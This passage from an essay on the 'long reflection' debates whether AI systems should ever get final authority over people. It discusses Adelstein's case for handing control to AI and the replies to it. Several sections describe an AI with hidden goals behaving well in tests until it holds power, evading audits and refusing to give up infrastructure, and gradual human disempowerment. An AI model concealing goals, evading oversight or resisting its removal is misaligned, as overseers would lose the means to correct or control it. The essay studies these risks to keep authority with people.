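An AI that can enforce any constitution could enforce one that guarantees free debate, limits every official's term and forbids anyone to claim the stars, or one that requires obedience to a dictator. It would use the same loyal machines, stored copies and checks against the original in both cases. MacAskill, quoted in Hanson's 2022 post, describes a related "lock-in paradox" in which people may have to lock in a few institutions to prevent a much more thorough lock-in of values.

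An open society is harder to protect than a dictatorship. A dictator can design citizens who never want to rebel, but an open society must let people argue against its rules, including the rules that protect argument. Its guardians also have to distinguish a change in public opinion from a takeover.

Being able to escape from a mistake can matter as much as avoiding it. Suppose an open society has a 0.1 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny each year. If tyranny is permanent, there is a 63 per cent chance that it takes hold within 1,000 years. If people instead have a 1 per cent chance each year of restoring openness, the society will spend only about 9 per cent of its time under tyranny in the long run. Perfect enforcement would make that recovery impossible. This is a reason to leave some weakness in any system of control, except where the system guards against extinction, from which nobody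 could recover.

### Hanson's objection

In his 2021 essay attacking the long reflection, Hanson argues that irreversible change is normal. Many small choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades their results are so widespread that reversing them would cost an enormous amount. Nobody planned for cities to depend on cars, for example, but rebuilding them all now would be very hard. A world authority would need far more intrusive powers to prevent every such change for centuries than to prevent a nuclear war.

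Hanson also fears that the reflection might never end. People who grew up in a static world devoted to discussing values might come to think it was ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. For example, if 20 groups of countries all had to agree, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of being willing to stop, the chance of all 20 agreeing would be only about 12 per cent.

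In his 2022 post, he adds that authorities powerful enough to promote reflection and limit competition might themselves cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears. He expects competition to make values converge eventually, but thinks a central regulator would make them converge much faster.

This is a serious objection to any plan that freezes society as a whole. But Hanson accepts that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time might be possible, to give people longer to think about especially important decisions. The dispute is therefore about how many changes have to wait, and for how long.

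### Stocker's objection

Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) raises the concern that Ord's first two stages can't be kept apart. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war, for example, might require a world government or a single power with all the nuclear weapons, and whether to create one is the kind of question people were meant to reflect on. The same applies if people need to enhance their own minds before they can reflect well.

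Early choices could also bias later thinking. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it. If people reached the long reflection by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems, its philosophers might be just as reluctant to conclude that this was wrong.

Stocker then argues that only authoritarian institutions could keep the arrangement from breaking down. If the reflection lasted 10,000 years, about 500 generations would have to make sacrifices for people they would never meet. Whoever broke the truce first might gain control of the galaxy, and the more people expected someone to break it, the less reason they would have to wait.

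Inspection can change the calculation, so that conclusion is too strong. Suppose a country expects to get half the galaxies if it waits, all of them if it launches early without being caught, and none if it is caught. If it cares only about the number of galaxies, it should wait whenever the chance of being caught is above 50 per cent. Inspectors might raise the chance that high without controlling what people read or how they live, although they would need access to every place where someone could prepare a launch.

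Stocker thinks the best reply to his objection is that AI could finish the reflection quickly. By one estimate he cites, all human thought to date amounts to about 10<sup>36</sup> computations, and a planet-sized computer could do 10<sup>42</sup> every second. If moral questions need only computation, the reflection might take days. He answers that people would first have to build the machine, and could make disastrous choices while doing so. This is the best part of his case, because even a three-year truce has to begin before the dangerous machine exists.

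### The objection from stagnation

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* suggests that people might become worse at thinking if they held back economic growth and expansion. In war and trade, people who misunderstand the world suffer for it. Without that pressure, ideas could spread because they were enjoyable to believe, made people look good or stigmatised anyone who disagreed. For example, according to the essay, Japan was at peace while it was closed to most foreigners but produced no great advance.

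People in a society without growth could also end up fighting over fixed resources. Those who can't get richer by producing more have a reason to demand a larger share, and moral arguments are a useful way to demand it. They would then choose arguments that support conclusions they had already reached.

MacAskill has suggested using migration as a test of how good societies are, since people tend to move to ones they consider better. The essay describes two weaknesses in this test. First, a pleasant society might depend on less pleasant ones, for example by having no children and relying on immigrants raised in them. Second, MacAskill has also suggested limiting each country's population so that none can dominate the rest, but once a popular country was full, migration would no longer show how many people wanted to live there.

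The warning about fixed resources is convincing, but competition is a poor guide to morality. Slave-owning societies traded and fought successfully for thousands of years. Competition rewards military strength and selling what people with money will buy, so it doesn't reliably expose wrong practices, especially when the victims have no power.

Humanity could postpone settling other stars without halting growth. Even a civilisation that already used all the sunlight reaching the Earth could increase its energy use by 2 per cent a year for about 1,000 years before it needed a second star. But countries would have to agree on how to share the Sun's energy, or growth within the solar system could decide who controlled the future.

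### Whether Ord's line can hold

In a 2026 comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord replied that the long reflection would delay only "radical technologies and choices", such as superintelligence or the spread of humanity through the galaxy. This answers the objection that all change would have to stop, but it doesn't show that people could identify the radical steps in time, or that the changes they allowed would leave the important questions open.

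| Step | Could it commit everyone? | Could others detect it? | Could a ban hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching probes to settle other stars | Yes | Probably, because launches need so much energy | Probably |
| Building superintelligence | Yes | Only with close inspection | Perhaps, though the boundary is vague |
| Ending ageing | Not directly, but rulers could stay in power much longer | Yes | Unlikely, because so many people would want it |
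| Choosing the values of children or digital minds | Yes, if enough people made similar choices | Partly | Only in part |
| Gradual cultural change | Yes, over time | Often only afterwards | No |

Ord's line is clearest for interstellar settlement. A probe either leaves the solar system or it doesn't, and few organisations could launch one. The line is harder to draw for superintelligence, because developers can approach it in small steps. Suppose a regulator approves any model that scores at most 5 per cent higher than the last on some measure of ability. After 50 approvals, the score could be more than 11 times as high, although no single step looked radical. The regulator would need both a limit on each increase and a fixed ceiling based on dangerous abilities.

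The line is weakest when millions of people make attractive choices for themselves. Curing ageing would save lives, and parents already try to pass on their values. But if rulers never died and children never disagreed with their parents, moral change might stop without anyone deciding to stop it. Ord could add some of these technologies to his list, but the longer the list became, the more it would resemble the regime Hanson fears.

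Ord partly answers Stocker by admitting that removing every trap before reflecting is a simplification. He wants the reflection to stay informal, which is compatible with formal limits on a few actions. A treaty can forbid interstellar launches, for example, without regulating how philosophers reflect.

Together, the objections rule out halting all change until ethics is solved. They still allow a short list of steps to be postponed, with temporary institutions to enforce the delay. People would have to accept that some irreversible changes will happen during the reflection, and concentrate on postponing those that could commit everyone at once.

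### Design features and warning signs

Every power the arrangement creates should expire unless people renew it. The renewal rule has to be strict enough to end a bad arrangement but not so strict that a few members can end a good one. Suppose 14 of 20 groups of countries have to vote for renewal, and each group decides independently. If each group has a 90 per cent chance of supporting the arrangement, it will pass 99.8 per cent of votes, but if each has a 50 per cent chance, it will pass only about 6 per cent. With a vote every 20 years, the popular arrangement would have an 89 per cent chance of being renewed for 1,000 years.

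A ban on irreversible acts needs a different kind of expiry from an official's emergency powers. Voters can grant those powers again after they lapse, but if a ban on interstellar launches lapses for a single day, somebody may launch. Such a ban should therefore end only after two failed renewal votes several years apart, which would give countries time to agree on a replacement. A government asking for longer and longer extensions, such as ten years, then 20, then 40, would be a clear warning sign.

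People also need somewhere to go if they dislike the society they live in. Even a singleton could protect societies with different laws and guarantee the right to move between them. Fixed voting shares would reduce the need for population limits, because a country would gain no votes by attracting immigrants. Observers should worry if governments restrict emigration or seize emigrants' property. They should also check whether a popular society depends on placing burdens on other societies.

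To protect dissent, the rules should allow people to publish criticism, forbid anyone to create minds that can't oppose the arrangement, and bar people who have made their own political beliefs unchangeable from powerful offices. Silence would not prove that everyone was content, so if opposition fell from 15 per cent of people in one decade to almost none in the next, investigators should find out whether the arrangement had improved or someone had altered the people.

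Finally, no single body should control enforcement. Suppose a would-be tyrant has a 10 per cent chance of capturing any one enforcement agency. If any use of force needs approval from three out of five independent agencies, the chance of capturing enough of them is only about 0.9 per cent. It rises to 10 per cent if all five use the same AI model and one hidden flaw gives access to them all. The agencies should therefore buy their systems from different developers and let outsiders inspect them. If an agency set up to stop interstellar launches asks for the power to monitor political speech, the other four should refuse, because it has no reason to do so.

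## Who has the final say, people or AI

Rules that expire and agencies that check one another both leave the final say with people, who can decline to renew a rule or refuse a request for more power. The alternative is handoff, which means giving AI systems the authority to make most high-stakes decisions, rather than only asking their advice. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, makes the strongest case for it in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. He would transfer power in stages, and only to AI that had met six conditions.

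### The case for handoff

Adelstein argues that AI could surpass people in virtue, competence and speed. Evolution shaped people without regard for morality, which limits their compassion and honesty. Developers train AI with moral aims in mind, and in principle they could make it as compassionate and honest as they liked. He suspects that if Claude had steadier preferences, he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. People may also be unable to solve some future problems, such as protecting a civilisation spread across galaxies from weapons that a small group could build, and some threats may develop faster than people can react.

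These arguments support giving AI different amounts of authority. An AI that has to stop an attack within seconds needs emergency powers, but it doesn't need to decide how people will use distant galaxies, a decision that could wait for centuries. A very competent AI could solve technical problems for a government that still chose the goals. Only the argument from virtue supports letting AI choose the goals, and virtue is harder to measure than speed or competence.

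Adelstein thinks advice from AI would not be enough, because people would ignore the parts they disliked and keep the errors they were most attached to. For example, almost all sentient beings are wild animals, but hardly anyone takes their suffering into account. He expects most people still wouldn't care much if a superintelligence told them this suffering was important.

He also wants AI whose values change as it reflects, since an AI that kept present-day values would preserve present-day mistakes. It should find and act on moral truths if there are any, and otherwise carry out the compromise that his parliament of moral theories would reach. He approves of Anthropic's guidance for Claude, which has a similar fallback. Anthropic hopes that Claude will follow a true universal ethics if one exists, and otherwise whatever consensus humanity's moral traditions would grow into. If neither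 exists, Claude should follow ideals such as honesty and care for everyone affected.

Adelstein guesses that a compromise would achieve less than 10 per cent of the value of the best world, and that a world nobody steered by any moral view would achieve less than 10 per cent of the compromise's value. If the best world is worth 100, continued human control would then be worth less than 1. The table shows the minimum chance of reaching the best world that would make a handoff worth attempting, for different values of human control. The value of 7 is close to MacAskill's estimate for the future as a whole, and 40 is a more hopeful guess.

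| If a failed handoff is worth | Human control worth 1 | Human control worth 7 | Human control worth 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 7% | 40% |
| −10 | 10% | 15% | 45% |
| −100 | 51% | 54% | 70% |

On Adelstein's figures, handing control to AI is worthwhile even with a small chance of success, if failure merely wastes the future. If failure could be as bad as success is good, the handoff needs a better than even chance of success, whatever human control is worth. The table also leaves out the option of waiting. People who keep control this year can hand it over next year, when they know more about the AI, so someone could accept all his figures and still want to delay.

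### Six conditions and how to check them

| Condition | What Adelstein wants to see | What could mislead the testers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Good behaviour even when the AI could get away with misbehaving, or evidence of its motives from inside the model | An AI that behaves well until it has power |
| Philosophical aptitude | Real interest in moral truth, and high ratings from professional philosophers | Arguments that persuade better than they reason |
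| No lock-in | Values that change in response to new evidence | An AI that only talks about being open-minded |
| Coherence | Preferences that stay stable unless there is good reason to change them | Stubbornness that looks like stability |
| Intelligence | Enough ability for each decision, and immense superiority before AI makes most of them | Skill that extends only to problems with checkable answers |
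| Testing | Success at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, then a period of making major decisions jointly with people | Success that depends on people being able to step in |

Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of alignment when the stakes are this high. If an AI gets 1,000 chances to misbehave and takes none of them, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3 per cent of the time. At close to that rate, it could still misbehave about 3,000 times in a million later decisions. An AI with hidden goals would also have good reason to behave well until people hand it the final say, a situation testers can't fully rehearse. Evidence from inside the model would be better, if researchers learn to read it reliably.

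Philosophical aptitude, like moral reasoning, needs tests that use planted flaws and messy new cases. Even a very good result would not solve a problem that a reader of the essay raised on Forethought's newsletter. If developers align an AI with human values and it then discovers that those values are wrong, following the truth would look like misalignment. If the AI proposed something that nearly everyone found appalling, testers might not know whether it had passed or failed.

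The conditions on lock-in and coherence are in tension, since the first requires values that can change and the second values that rarely do. Testers could check both by giving the AI sound and flawed arguments for the same conclusion and seeing whether only the sound ones persuade it. Adelstein notes that current models already express more concern about lock-in than most people do, but that shows only what they say. A more informative test would be to ask an AI that manages a budget to write the procedure for its own removal, and then pay outside experts to look for loopholes.

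Intelligence is the easiest condition to measure, but greater intelligence makes the others harder to check. People can supervise an adviser slightly smarter than they are. Adelstein, however, wants AI to be immensely smarter than people before it makes most decisions, and by then people would be least able to judge its motives or philosophy. An AI that passed the other tests earlier would have to take them again if it became much more capable.

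His last condition, a record of success at lower-stakes work, is sensible but limited. An AI might run a company well because its profits can be measured, its customers can leave and courts can punish it, yet govern badly without those checks.

Passing all six tests would still leave considerable doubt. If each pass had a 95 per cent chance of being correct, and the errors were independent, the chance that the AI met all six conditions would be about 74 per cent. That is enough for every row of the table, but only just for the most demanding one. The errors might also share a cause, because an AI good at deceiving testers could fool them about several conditions at once.

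### Keeping people in charge

Carlsmith prefers AI that follows instructions and strengthens the ways people already reflect and decide. People would then have to check that the AI was obedient and truthful, which is difficult, but not that its whole moral outlook was sound. The main drawback is that an obedient AI also gives more power to whoever instructs it.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that markets and democratic government, suitably adapted, are the best way to manage even a future of AI and space settlement. They compare people who expect a crisis to Marx, who correctly noticed falling wages and concentrated wealth in early industrial economies but did not foresee that voters would create welfare states. They argue that democracy does not require voters to know which policy is best, only to notice when things are going badly and remove the people in charge.

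Under their argument, supporters of handoff must choose between two versions. In the first, society has to obey the AI's conclusions, which is illiberal. In the second, the AI defends its proposals in public debate like anyone else and has no special power to carry them out. Goldstein and Salib suspect the second version might change little, because the AI could fail to persuade people. Adelstein makes the same prediction but treats it as a reason for handoff. They disagree about whether the people or the AI is more likely to be wrong when people have heard the AI's reasons and still reject its proposals.

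Adelstein thinks that past societies with AI advisers might have given up some of their worst practices but would have kept others, and that the same is probably true of societies today. Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful about persuasion. They argue that a group can avoid unwelcome moral arguments by cutting itself off, but may then die out, while a group that tries to convert others has to listen to them and risks being converted itself. They acknowledge that this favours moral progress only if open debate tends to spread true ideas rather than catchy ones.

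Their defence also has a gap on digital minds, where Adelstein's case is strongest. They mostly measure welfare by how well people satisfy their preferences, and markets and elections serve those with money and votes. If the law let digital minds neither own money nor vote, markets and elections could work perfectly while those minds suffered.

### Values a society works out for itself

Another objection to handoff would apply even if the AI were always right. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, distinguishes learning, which gives people more accurate beliefs, from becoming, which changes what they value. AI can speed up learning enormously. But suppose it simulates someone's future and reports that, with enough reflection, they would value a certain crystalline structure above everything else, or give up their desire for revenge. Hearing this doesn't make them care about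 crystals or stop wanting revenge. Torges argues that people change by going through the reflection themselves, and that being told the result can't replace it.

Predicting people's choices doesn't help either. If an AI tells someone that they will choose X, and they would have chosen X anyway, the prediction has saved them no reflection. If they choose X because of the prediction, the AI has in effect made the choice. So Torges would rather use AI as a mentor or coach than as an oracle. He thinks a society that accepted the conclusions of its simulated future selves would be letting strangers decide its whole future, and would have to live in the world they chose while still holding its present values.

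Adelstein answers that people have reason to do what they would want if they knew more. If someone is about to drink from a glass and would put it down if they knew it held poison, they should put it down. One reader posted an AI-written critique of the essay. The critique points out that in this example the person's belief changes, but their aim of staying alive does not. Moral reflection might change the aim itself. Another reader quoted the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi on the marsh pheasant, which has to walk a hundred steps for each drink but would not choose to live in a cage, even if it were treated like a king.

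Adelstein's better reply is that unless somebody locks values in, they will drift so far over thousands of years that present-day people would find them alien, with or without a handoff to AI. That is true, but people who live through gradual change can argue about each step, and a handoff would remove most of their influence.

Collective authorship matters most for questions about how a society wants to live, such as what to celebrate or how much to compete. It matters less when the harm falls on someone who has no part in the discussion. A digital mind in agony gains nothing from letting humanity reach the right conclusion at its own pace. So Torges's argument is compatible with protecting such minds early and leaving people to work out the rest.

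### Legitimacy, consent and public opinion

Adelstein suspects that democratic participation is valuable only because it leads to good decisions. Societies already let elected representatives make most decisions, deny children the vote, and develop cancer treatments without asking people who know nothing about medicine. But voters can dismiss their representatives and children grow up, whereas a full handoff to AI would make most adults permanent subjects. Many democrats also think that people who must live under the same rules are entitled to an equal say in making them, and that even an excellent ruler wrongs them by taking that say away.

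Adelstein answers that the stakes are too large for this to be decisive. Bostrom suggested that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, so Adelstein thinks handoff might greatly benefit billions of beings for each human who lost political power. But any group convinced it knows how to create a vast good future could use the same argument to justify a coup.

Goldstein and Salib give an example in which a small group of well-meaning people could seize power and guide society indefinitely. The group has a 20 per cent chance of success, which would lead to a future worth 50 per cent of what is possible. Liberal institutions would certainly lead to a future worth 45 per cent. The coup is therefore worth 10 per cent on average, and it would need more than a 90 per cent chance of success to be the better choice.

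In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that much of the study of existential risk relied on a single outlook, combining transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong focus on the far future, which most people do not share. They wanted a wider range of researchers and more democratic control over decisions about such risks. The criticism also applies to handoff, because if a few philosophers decide what counts as good moral reasoning, their tests could select AI that reasons as they do. A parliament of moral theories would represent other views, but somebody would still choose the theories and count their supporters. One of Adelstein's readers, who voted for Brexit, doubts that AI could work out people's values from existing data, saying that everyone who tries to explain that vote gets the reasons wrong.

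Some people would reject the whole project. If 80 per cent of the world voted for handoff, 1.6 billion people could still object, and they would have nowhere else to go. Supporters can fairly reply that refusing a handoff would also impose an outcome on those who wanted one. However, as Goldstein and Salib point out, people who lose an election usually accept the result because they may win the next one. People who lost a vote on irreversible handoff would not have that chance.

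Surveys suggest that Americans would be wary of giving AI the final say. In an AP-NORC poll, eight in ten adults wanted the US government to prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), and people had little confidence in either political party to manage AI (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. People were much more worried about others using AI to do harm than about AI itself threatening them. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a similar wish for influence, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

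These answers count against giving AI the final say soon. They are weaker evidence against giving it to AI that had passed years of tests, since respondents were probably thinking of today's systems and companies. People who distrust both parties might also prefer a well-tested AI to their current politicians. Pollsters could describe several arrangements, from AI only giving advice to AI having the final say, and ask people in many countries to choose one before and after hearing the arguments. A large majority for one arrangement would show what people might accept, though not who was right.

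### Digital minds and a division of space

Adelstein's most original reply to the charge that handoff would disenfranchise people is that human control could disenfranchise far more beings. He expects nearly all future minds to be digital. If they can think and feel, liberal principles seem to require that they have rights, and once they can vote, they will greatly outnumber human voters. Applying democracy consistently would then lead to handoff.

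The argument is powerful if such minds already exist, but it conflates two proposals. Giving digital minds the vote would give power to whatever minds people had happened to create, while Adelstein wants power to go to AI that has passed his tests. A trillion digital voters might be selfish or badly informed. He also counts minds that don't exist yet, and whoever holds power will decide how many to create and what they want. Meanwhile, the law could protect digital minds from being made to suffer without giving them control of the government, as it does for children and some animals.

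Goldstein and Salib take a middle position. In *Liberalism Forever*, an episode of Forethought's podcast, they say they would rather give votes to AIs that have their own values than defer to AI entirely. They acknowledge in their paper that copying AIs could ruin elections, because whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that merely serve a particular person, limiting how fast the others can reproduce, requiring some random variation in new AIs' political views, or capping AIs' total share of the vote.

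A cap on AIs' share of the vote would need to be lower than people might expect. If AIs held a third of the votes and voted together, they would need only a quarter of human votes to reach half the total. With a tenth of the votes, they would need about 44 per cent of human votes. A constitution would have to fix the cap, or the first majority that AIs helped to form could raise it.

Adelstein also suggests dividing space. Humans would keep the solar system and a generous share of other resources, and reflective AI would decide how to use the rest. As in the bargain over 1,000 galaxies, both sides could get nearly everything they wanted. He thinks the arrangement is worth it even though humans might go on making moral mistakes in their own region.

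The main weakness of this deal is enforcement. The Milky Way alone contains more than 100 billion stars, so an AI that controlled nearly all of them would soon be far too strong for the people around one star to hold it to its promises. Many people would also object to what it did elsewhere, and Adelstein concedes that most might be horrified if the best use of space turned out to be filling it with vast numbers of barely happy lives. He also points out that distant resources take a very long time to reach, which is a reason to divide them later. Until then, people need only stop anyone from claiming them.

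### Capture by a company or state

Handing the final say to AI would also give people a reason to try to seize control of it. Power is already unequal, but according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. A LessWrong post with the same title argues that AI could concentrate power further even if it reliably did what its operators wanted, because they would no longer need other people's work. States could then stop answering to their citizens.

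One reader argued against Adelstein in the comments that companies and states can rewrite an AI's mind, which nobody can yet do to a person, so whoever held that power could take over every institution the AI ran. Adelstein replied that an AI controlled by a company or state presumably wouldn't be virtuous, so it wouldn't meet his conditions. The reader answered that its makers could build a virtuous AI, wait until society trusted it with power, and only then change it.

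This is a serious objection, because passing a test is weak evidence about what someone may do to the system afterwards. If the chance of capture were 0.5 per cent a year, it would be about 63 per cent over 200 years. Human institutions face similar risks, but a would-be dictator has to win over or defeat many separate people, while anyone who captured a single governing AI would control everything at once.

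Adelstein proposes an international project to build the governing AI and tight restrictions on creating advanced AI, much as governments forbid private groups to build nuclear bombs. AIs from several developers would have to agree before acting, and outside investigators, both human and AI, would check that the AIs weren't colluding. These are good precautions, but they need strong human institutions to enforce them, and those institutions would have to keep some power after the handoff.

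### Losing influence without a decision

People might also lose control without choosing to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Goldstein and Salib discuss, argues that once AI does most work better than people, the economy, culture and government could gradually stop serving human interests. For instance, a state that raised its money by taxing AI profits would have little reason to do what its citizens wanted.

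Goldstein and Salib reply that voters would demand a share of the wealth before they starved. People who received a share would still be the main customers, so businesses would keep serving them. Goldstein and Salib also question the comparison with oil states that ignore their citizens. Those governments own the oil themselves and need few people to extract it, whereas citizens who owned AI could shut down production or refuse to pay tax. Norway has great oil wealth, but its government is responsive because its leaders still have to win elections.

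That reply works while elections decide who governs. On the podcast, Goldstein and Salib themselves discuss how AGI could make autocracy more competitive by supplying loyal officials and soldiers, so that a ruler would no longer need a human coalition. A government could then seize the AI, cancel the next election and withstand any strike. Their argument is therefore best read as a reason to keep elections, ownership and the armed forces under broad human control before AI becomes that capable.

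Adelstein objects much less to people losing influence gradually, as long as the process favours conscientious AI over systems built to maximise profit. He expects that some steps, such as giving AI control of the legal system, would still require a deliberate choice, and that people could insist on his conditions then. But if judges had approved nearly every AI recommendation for ten years, making the arrangement official might seem like a formality.

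Governments could check for this drift. Suppose officials overrule the AI in 10 per cent of cases in its first year and in 0.1 per cent ten years later. The AI may have improved, or the officials may have stopped checking. Auditors could find out which by adding deliberately bad recommendations to the ones officials review. If officials once caught 70 per cent of them and now catch 5 per cent, the AI is already making the decisions.

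### Four ways to share authority

| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who can veto | What people can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | People or AI | Voters and their governments | Any decision whose effects can be undone |
| Joint decision | People or AI | People and AI | The same, and each can stop the other's irreversible steps |
| Agreement among independent AIs | Any of the AIs | Each of the AIs | Only what the rules allow them to take back |
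| Full handoff | AI | Nobody outside it | Nothing, unless the AI permits it |

Adelstein accepts joint decisions as a temporary stage, but thinks a human veto would eventually do harm, like letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. In that comparison, the beginner and Carlsen both want to win, and everyone agrees on what winning is. A human veto over decisions about humanity's future would guard against the possibility that the AI's goals differ from people's.

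A human veto can be worthwhile even when the AI usually knows better. Suppose an AI makes 100 proposals, of which 95 are good. Human reviewers wrongly block a fifth of the good ones and catch three of the five bad ones. The veto then blocks 19 good proposals and three bad ones, so it is worth having if a bad proposal does more than about six times as much harm as a good one does good. That may not be true of everyday policy, but it probably is of irreversible steps, especially as people can approve a good proposal later but can't undo a ruinous one.

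Requiring AIs to agree avoids relying on a single system, but it protects people much less if the AIs share a flaw, as models with similar training may. The reader who warned Adelstein about capture also argued that a few conspirators could manipulate all the AIs. Agreement among AIs is therefore more useful alongside a human veto than in place of one.

Whether people could take power back matters as much as who holds the veto. On Forethought's podcast, Adelstein and Fin Moorhouse discuss whether handoff should be reversible or whether humanity should bind itself so that it can't give in to a later temptation to undo it. In his essay, Adelstein wants an early handoff to be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. The AI-written critique objects that no law could force a vastly more intelligent system to give up the infrastructure it ran. To take power back in practice,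 people would need to control the data centres' power supply and keep enough trained staff to govern without AI.

The sensible arrangement for now is to divide authority by the kind of decision:

- **Emergencies:** AI may act first within narrow limits, with its powers ending after a few days unless people renew them.
- **Ordinary policy:** Governments decide, and publish their reasons when they reject the AI's advice.
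- **Irreversible steps:** A large human majority and several independently built AIs must all agree.
- **Changes to these rules:** AI may propose them, but only people can approve them, in two votes several years apart.

Governments could give the AI more powers as it builds a track record, starting with decisions that they can check and undo. They should also practise taking those powers back. Once a year, for example, human officials could run a randomly chosen department for a month without AI. If they can no longer manage this, the government should return some of the AI's work to people before giving the AI more powers.
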